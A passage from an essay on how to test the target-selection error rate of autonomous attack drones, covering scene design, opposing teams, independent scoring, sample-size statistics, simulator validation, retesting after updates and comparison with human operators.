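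Non-targets should appear in realistic numbers and in a realistic mix. If the software mistakes covered pickups for carriers, testers would miss the problem on a range with only hatchbacks and greatly overestimate the software's average error rate on one with only covered pickups. The vehicles should also be as crowded as they are in real traffic, where they hide one another.

In perhaps a third of the scenes, the right answer should be to attack nothing. Software that picks the object with the highest confidence score may choose correctly when a carrier is present, because the carrier outscores the pickup, but it will select the pickup when the carrier is gone. A test with a target in every scene would hide this fault. Some of the scenes without a valid target should be ones the software cannot resolve, such as the man with a rifle who may be a farmer.

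### An opponent, an outside scorer and a failure rule

The opposing team should try to hide carriers from the drone and trick it into choosing non-targets. Its members should see the result of each run before they plan the next, because an enemy would learn in the same way. They also need an incentive to win, several days to work, and any information an enemy could get from a captured drone.

The team's runs need a separate score. The team looks for the drone's weakest point, so its scenes are not a random sample, and mixing them with the other 57 would make the error rate depend on the team's skill. It is more useful to report what worked, how long the team took to find it and how often it worked again. The rules could include automatic failure if the team can cause a wrongful selection at will, whatever the drone's average error rate, since an enemy who found such a trick would keep using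 it.

Someone other than the developer has to score the flights, because many scoring decisions are close and the developer gains from settling them in its own favour. In the StormBreaker bomb's main test, reclassifying two releases moved the reliability figure by three percentage points. The scorer also needs to see the developer's training images to confirm that the system was not trained on the test vehicles. The Department of Defense advises its test organisations to get this access written into the contract.

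The failure rule should state how many errors the drone may make, which flights count and what happens after a failure. Without it, someone can explain away any error, for example by saying that no real farmer would own such a tarpaulin. The rule should also limit repeat attempts. A version with a true error rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits 20 such versions, each to a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The report should therefore list every attempt.

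The limit also has to be a fixed number that people chose. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes a way for simulated tests to weight ethical measures without a person, based on how much each measure varies. If casualties are high in every scenario, they should get less weight because they don't help to tell the options apart. That makes sense for choosing between plans, but it would be perverse as a pass mark, because it would give less weight to the errors of a drone that selected the farmer in every scene. The method also assumes that good measures of harm already exist, and for target selection, measuring the error rate is the hard part.

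### Why the example needs 57 scenes

To show with 95% confidence that the drone errs in at most 1 in 100 encounters with non-targets, testers need 299 independent encounters with no errors. Encounters in the same scene are not independent, so more are needed. With ten encounters per scene and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the testers need 1.9 times as many, or about 569 encounters across 57 scenes.

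They could choose a different number of encounters per scene. With the correlation still at 0.1, the requirement changes as follows:

| Non-targets per scene | Encounters needed | Scenes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 419 | 84 |
| 10 | 569 | 57 |
| 20 | 868 | 44 |
| 50 | 1,765 | 36 |

Putting more non-targets in each scene reduces the number of scenes the testers must build, but the reduction soon levels off. They would need 30 scenes even if each contained an unlimited number of non-targets.

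The correlation is the least certain number in the calculation. If it is 0.3 and each scene has ten non-targets, the test needs 1,107 encounters over 111 scenes. Testers should estimate the correlation from a small pilot, in scenes hard enough that the software makes some errors, and then plan with a cautious value.

A clean result would support the 1% limit for the whole mix of non-targets, but only a much looser limit for any one kind. If each scene has one covered pickup, the drone meets 57 of them, and a clean result rules out only an error rate above about 5% for covered pickups. An army that expects to meet many covered pickups should write a separate limit for them into the claim.

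The same flights can test recall, the other half of the claim. If 38 of the 57 scenes contain two carriers each, the drone has 76 chances to select a target. It would have to succeed in about 68 of them to support a recall of 80% at the same confidence.

If the testers allow one error, they need about 899 encounters over 90 scenes, but the chance that a drone with a true error rate of 0.1% passes rises from 74% to about 92%. The real improvement is probably smaller because errors tend to cluster within scenes. If the drone is expensive, running 33 more scenes may cost less than wrongly rejecting it.

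### Simulation, unarmed flights and live fire

No single kind of test can supply all the evidence, as the Department of Defense concludes in its guidebook. Simulation covers the most conditions, unarmed flights give the most trustworthy record of which targets the drone selects, and live-fire tests show whether the armed drone behaves like the unarmed one.

Testers can simulate a child on the track with a burning barn behind her thousands of times without endangering anyone. Simulation is best used to search for scenes in which the drone makes a strange choice. The testers then build those scenes on the range and see whether the real drone does the same. Some software runs properly only in real time, which limits how many scenes a simulator can cover. At that speed, one computer would take 116 days to run a million ten-second encounters.

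Unarmed flights over role players and target vehicles should provide the 57 scenes. The camera, dust, shadows and people are real, and the log records what the drone would have attacked. The flights do not include the armed drone's final approach to a person.

The testers could repeat ten of the scenes with live fire, using an armed drone, target vehicles and dummies. They would check that the drone selects what the unarmed drone selected, hits that object and breaks off when it should. Ten attacks are far too few to support the claim on their own, but they can expose a difference between the armed and unarmed drones that would undermine the other results.

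### Checking the simulator

A simulator can misrepresent the world, so testers have to check it against range data. CNAS (2024) recommends that testers state in every test plan how far they rely on simulation and how they will validate it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, likewise wants live data used to validate digital models and keep them up to date.

The most direct way to check the simulator is to rebuild real range scenes in it, run the same drone software in both settings, and compare the software's decisions object by object. Error rates can match even when the simulator predicts none of the individual errors. For example, the drone might wrongly select four of 200 non-targets on the range and a different four of the same 200 in the simulator.

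This check is harder when the drone performs well, because if the software makes no mistakes on the range, the testers can't learn whether the simulator would have predicted one. They can instead use an older, worse version of the software, include very difficult scenes, or compare confidence scores rather than final choices. They should also hold back some range scenes when adjusting the simulator. Yuan and Zhang made this separation in their reconstructed scenes, using some camera views for calibration and others for the final measurement.

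*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of simulator can matter. The researchers used only simulated images to train programs to recognise the ten types of vehicle in the MSTAR radar collection. One simulator, MOCEM, finds the simple shapes that dominate a radar echo, such as plates and corners, and calculates each one's contribution with a formula. The other, Salsa, follows rays as they bounce around the vehicle. The 3D models, surface materials and learning method were the same for both.

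On the real images, the programs trained with MOCEM were right 80.58% of the time and those trained with Salsa 86.35%. Training on both sets of images raised accuracy to 87.91%. Two respectable simulators of the same vehicles thus gave results nearly six percentage points apart, and combining them added less than two points to the better result. Both simplify the physics in related ways, so they may share some errors that combining them can't remove.

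The programs recognised the D7, a bulldozer, 99% of the time but mistook 20.4% of the T-72 images for the T-62, a similar tank. Confusing the two tanks would hardly matter to an army that faces both, and counting them as one class raised the overall score to 92.14%. The bulldozer result is encouraging, but one bulldozer can't represent all civilian vehicles.

Camus and colleagues took their 3D models from the internet and didn't adjust them to match the vehicles in the test images, which makes their score a more believable guide to performance in the field. They report that an earlier method reached almost 95% on another collection, where the simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones, but only 66% in a slightly less favourable setting. They also report similar results to their own on a second set of real measurements, which the team that trained the programs had never seen.

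The researchers conclude that real images seem more useful for adjusting simulators and checking programs than for training. Their study concerns training, so it is only indirect evidence about simulated tests. Still, if changing the simulator can shift accuracy by six points, a simulated error rate of 0.5% is weak evidence that a system meets a 1% limit until that rate has been compared with results from the test range.

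### Eight assumptions and a drone that changes

All this evidence is about the drone on the days of the test. Applying it to a drone in service requires an argument that the two are alike in the ways that matter. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight assumptions that such arguments usually make. It found them behind 240 testing practices in 26 documents, mostly American, British and from NATO.

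They were writing about AI agents, which plan, use other software and remember earlier work, in systems that advise military commanders. They left ordinary recognition software out of their study, and they inferred the problems by reasoning, without running experiments. But most of the assumptions carry over to a drone whose developers keep updating it:

| Assumption | What it means for the drone's test | What could break it |
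|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | Testers know the kinds of thing the drone can do | An update lets it resume searching after it loses a target |
| Known inputs | Testers know what information it will receive | It starts to accept sightings from other drones |
| Fixed connections | It has the same sensors and links as in the test | The army adds a thermal camera |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials measure one stable process | The software carries something over from one flight to the next |
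| Current evidence | May's result still applies in August | Retraining, a scratched lens or a new enemy vehicle |
| Stable objective | It pursues the same goal throughout | It changes its order of priority in flight |
| Parts that combine predictably | A recogniser that works alone also works in the drone | A new recogniser feeds an old tracker |
| Effective supervision | The safety pilot understands it and has time to act | One pilot has to watch 20 drones |

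Repeatability is less of a problem for a simple drone than for an AI agent. A fixed recogniser will normally classify the same image the same way, while an agent's early choices affect its later ones, so small differences can grow. A drone is more like an agent if it stores data about earlier attacks or learns during a flight. Testers would then have to start each trial with the same stored data, and repeat some trials with different data.

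The Department of Defense notes in its manual that training on the same data several times can produce different models, so an army that approves a retraining method has not tested every model the method produces. Its testers could train five models on the same images and fly them through the same scenes. If their error rates differ widely, each model needs its own approval.

The assumption that evidence stays current is the most likely to fail. Armies usually test again after a declared change, such as a new software version. Richard and colleagues point out that an AI agent's behaviour can change without one, because its memory grows. For a drone with fixed software, the change is more likely to be in its environment. If the enemy starts to use a new carrier in July, the May result may no longer describe the drone's performance.

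American guidance is also incomplete for drones that take orders in ordinary language. The Department of Defense's manual does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department plans to add both when methods for testing them mature.

### Retesting after an update

Testers could check a new version in a night by replaying the camera footage from all 57 scenes and comparing its choices with the old version's. If the developer has never seen the footage, a replay without errors is evidence about how well the new version recognizes objects. If the developer used those scenes to correct an error, the replay shows only that the correction worked there. Testers then need new scenes, and should expect to keep building them.

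A replay also can't show where the new version would have flown, so testers need some new flights after every update that affects the drone's route. They should run the tests on the drone's own computer, since developers often shrink a model to fit it, and the smaller version may choose different targets.

Richard and colleagues describe detecting gradual change by keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, giving it a sample of the inputs from real missions, and comparing its answers with those of the system in use. For the drone, a person would look at every image on which the two versions disagree. The comparison shows where the new version has changed, but it doesn't show which version is right or reveal errors that both versions make.

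They also suggest borrowing from medicine, where American regulators can approve a limited range of future changes in advance. An army could let the developer add images of known carriers without a full retest, but require one for any new type of target. Approvals could expire on a set date or after a set number of updates, and a named official could be responsible for renewing them.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

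Six weeks of unarmed flights is a modest amount of testing for a weapon that an army intends to buy by the thousand. StormBreaker's main operational test took 11 months and used 59 bombs. The objection that testing is too burdensome is much stronger for stricter limits. At the 0.02% rate that the earlier crowded scene required, the same design would need about 2,850 scenes, or nearly four years of daily flying at two scenes a day. No army at war will test for that long, but it can support a weaker claim and keep the drone away from crowds, or have a person approve each attack.

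The army has good reason to withhold some results, because a published list of the conditions in which the drone fails would help the enemy. It could still publish the claim's error limit, the number of scenes, encounters and errors, the failure rule, and who kept the score. It would keep secret the opposing team's successful tricks and the exact scenes, which have to be kept from the developer anyway. Outsiders would have to trust the scorer, but they would know how much evidence there was.

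The objection about speed is harder to answer, since an enemy can change its habits within weeks. CNAS (2025) calls for agile and iterative testing that keeps pace with the technology. An army could keep a range ready with hired vehicles, trained role players and unused scenes, so that testers don't start from nothing each time. They could run a new version on old footage the night it arrives and begin flying it the next morning.

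If troops need the drone before the test is complete, the army can field it on partial evidence and state how limited that evidence is. Ten scenes without an error, each with ten non-targets, would only rule out an error rate above about 5.5%. A commander might accept that limit on an empty stretch of front but not near a village. Knowing the limit is a better basis for the decision than knowing only that the drone has passed its tests so far.

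### Comparing the software with human operators

People also attack the wrong vehicle, so supporters of autonomous weapons argue that testers should compare the software with trained operators rather than with a standard of zero errors. This is fair, because if operators wrongly select 3% of non-targets and the drone wrongly selects 1%, rejecting the drone for its errors could leave more civilians in danger.

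In a fair comparison, human operators would see the drone's video from the same flights as the autonomous system, have the same time to decide, and be marked by the same scorer. They should work a normal shift with a normal number of screens, because a rested operator who knows it is a test may be unusually careful. Neither the operators nor the system should have seen the vehicles before.

The testers also need enough errors to compare. If the operators make six errors over 299 independent encounters and the software makes none, the difference is probably real. If the two were equally good, each error would be as likely to come from one as from the other, and the chance that the operators made all six would be 1 in 64. But if the operators make four errors and the software two, a split at least that favourable to the software would occur by chance about a third of the time.

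Even if the software has a real advantage over human operators, its errors may be more likely to cause a disaster, because every copy has the same faults, whereas operators differ from one another. If one operator mistakes covered pickups for carriers, her colleagues may not, but if the software makes that mistake, a thousand drones may make it on the same day. Richard and colleagues raise a similar concern about military AI agents, many of which could fail together because they share the same underlying model. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore carry different risks of disaster.

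The result may also hold only under the conditions tested. An operator who sees an unfamiliar kind of vehicle can hesitate or ask a colleague, while software may label it with high confidence. Scenes in which the right answer is to attack nothing are useful for measuring this difference. Testers should also include a third arrangement, in which the software proposes targets and a person approves them, because an army may be able to choose it over the other two.

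A system can select targets better than people do and still not be good enough to use. If the system and people both wrongly select one vehicle in ten near a village, their equal performance is no reason for the army to use either there.

### What no test can reproduce

However much an army spends, its testers can't reproduce live fire at people, real fear, or an enemy who has months to find a weakness and may die if he doesn't. They also can't test with next year's vehicles.

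Testers can respond by claiming less. Richard and colleagues conclude that the published evidence can't support broad claims about AI agents, but that narrower ones are possible as methods mature. They point to the makers of self-driving cars, who declare the roads, weather and speeds for which a car is designed and test within those limits. Staying within such limits is harder in war, because the enemy can change the conditions on purpose. Still, if testers can't stage a convincing surrender, an army can keep the drone away from places where soldiers are likely to surrender.

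Such limits are useful only if the drone stays within them. A clock can keep it from attacking at night, and a map can keep it inside the strip as long as it can determine its position. The limit "only among vehicles like those in the test" is much harder to enforce, because the drone would have to detect when a vehicle is unlike them. That ability needs its own trials, with vehicles chosen to differ from those in the original test.

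The maker also cannot save a failed test by narrowing the claim afterwards, because the narrower claim needs new scenes. If the drone's only error came in the evening, its maker may propose to drop evenings from the envelope. That would remove a third of the scenes, and the other 38 would support a limit of only about 1.5%. Even that limit is too generous, because the maker dropped evenings after seeing the result.

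The other response is to keep monitoring the weapon once it is in use. The Department of Defense tells testers to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. It also tells them to detect promptly when incoming data start to differ from the test data. For the drone, this could mean comparing each day's images with the test images and having a person review a random sample of its choices, including objects it did not select. Monitoring finds some errors only after they have done harm, and it misses much of what happens when the radio link fails. However, an unfamiliar vehicle may appear in the images before any drone has selected it. If a new model of farm truck becomes common near the front, the army can suspend autonomous attacks there until its testers have tested the drone with one on the range.
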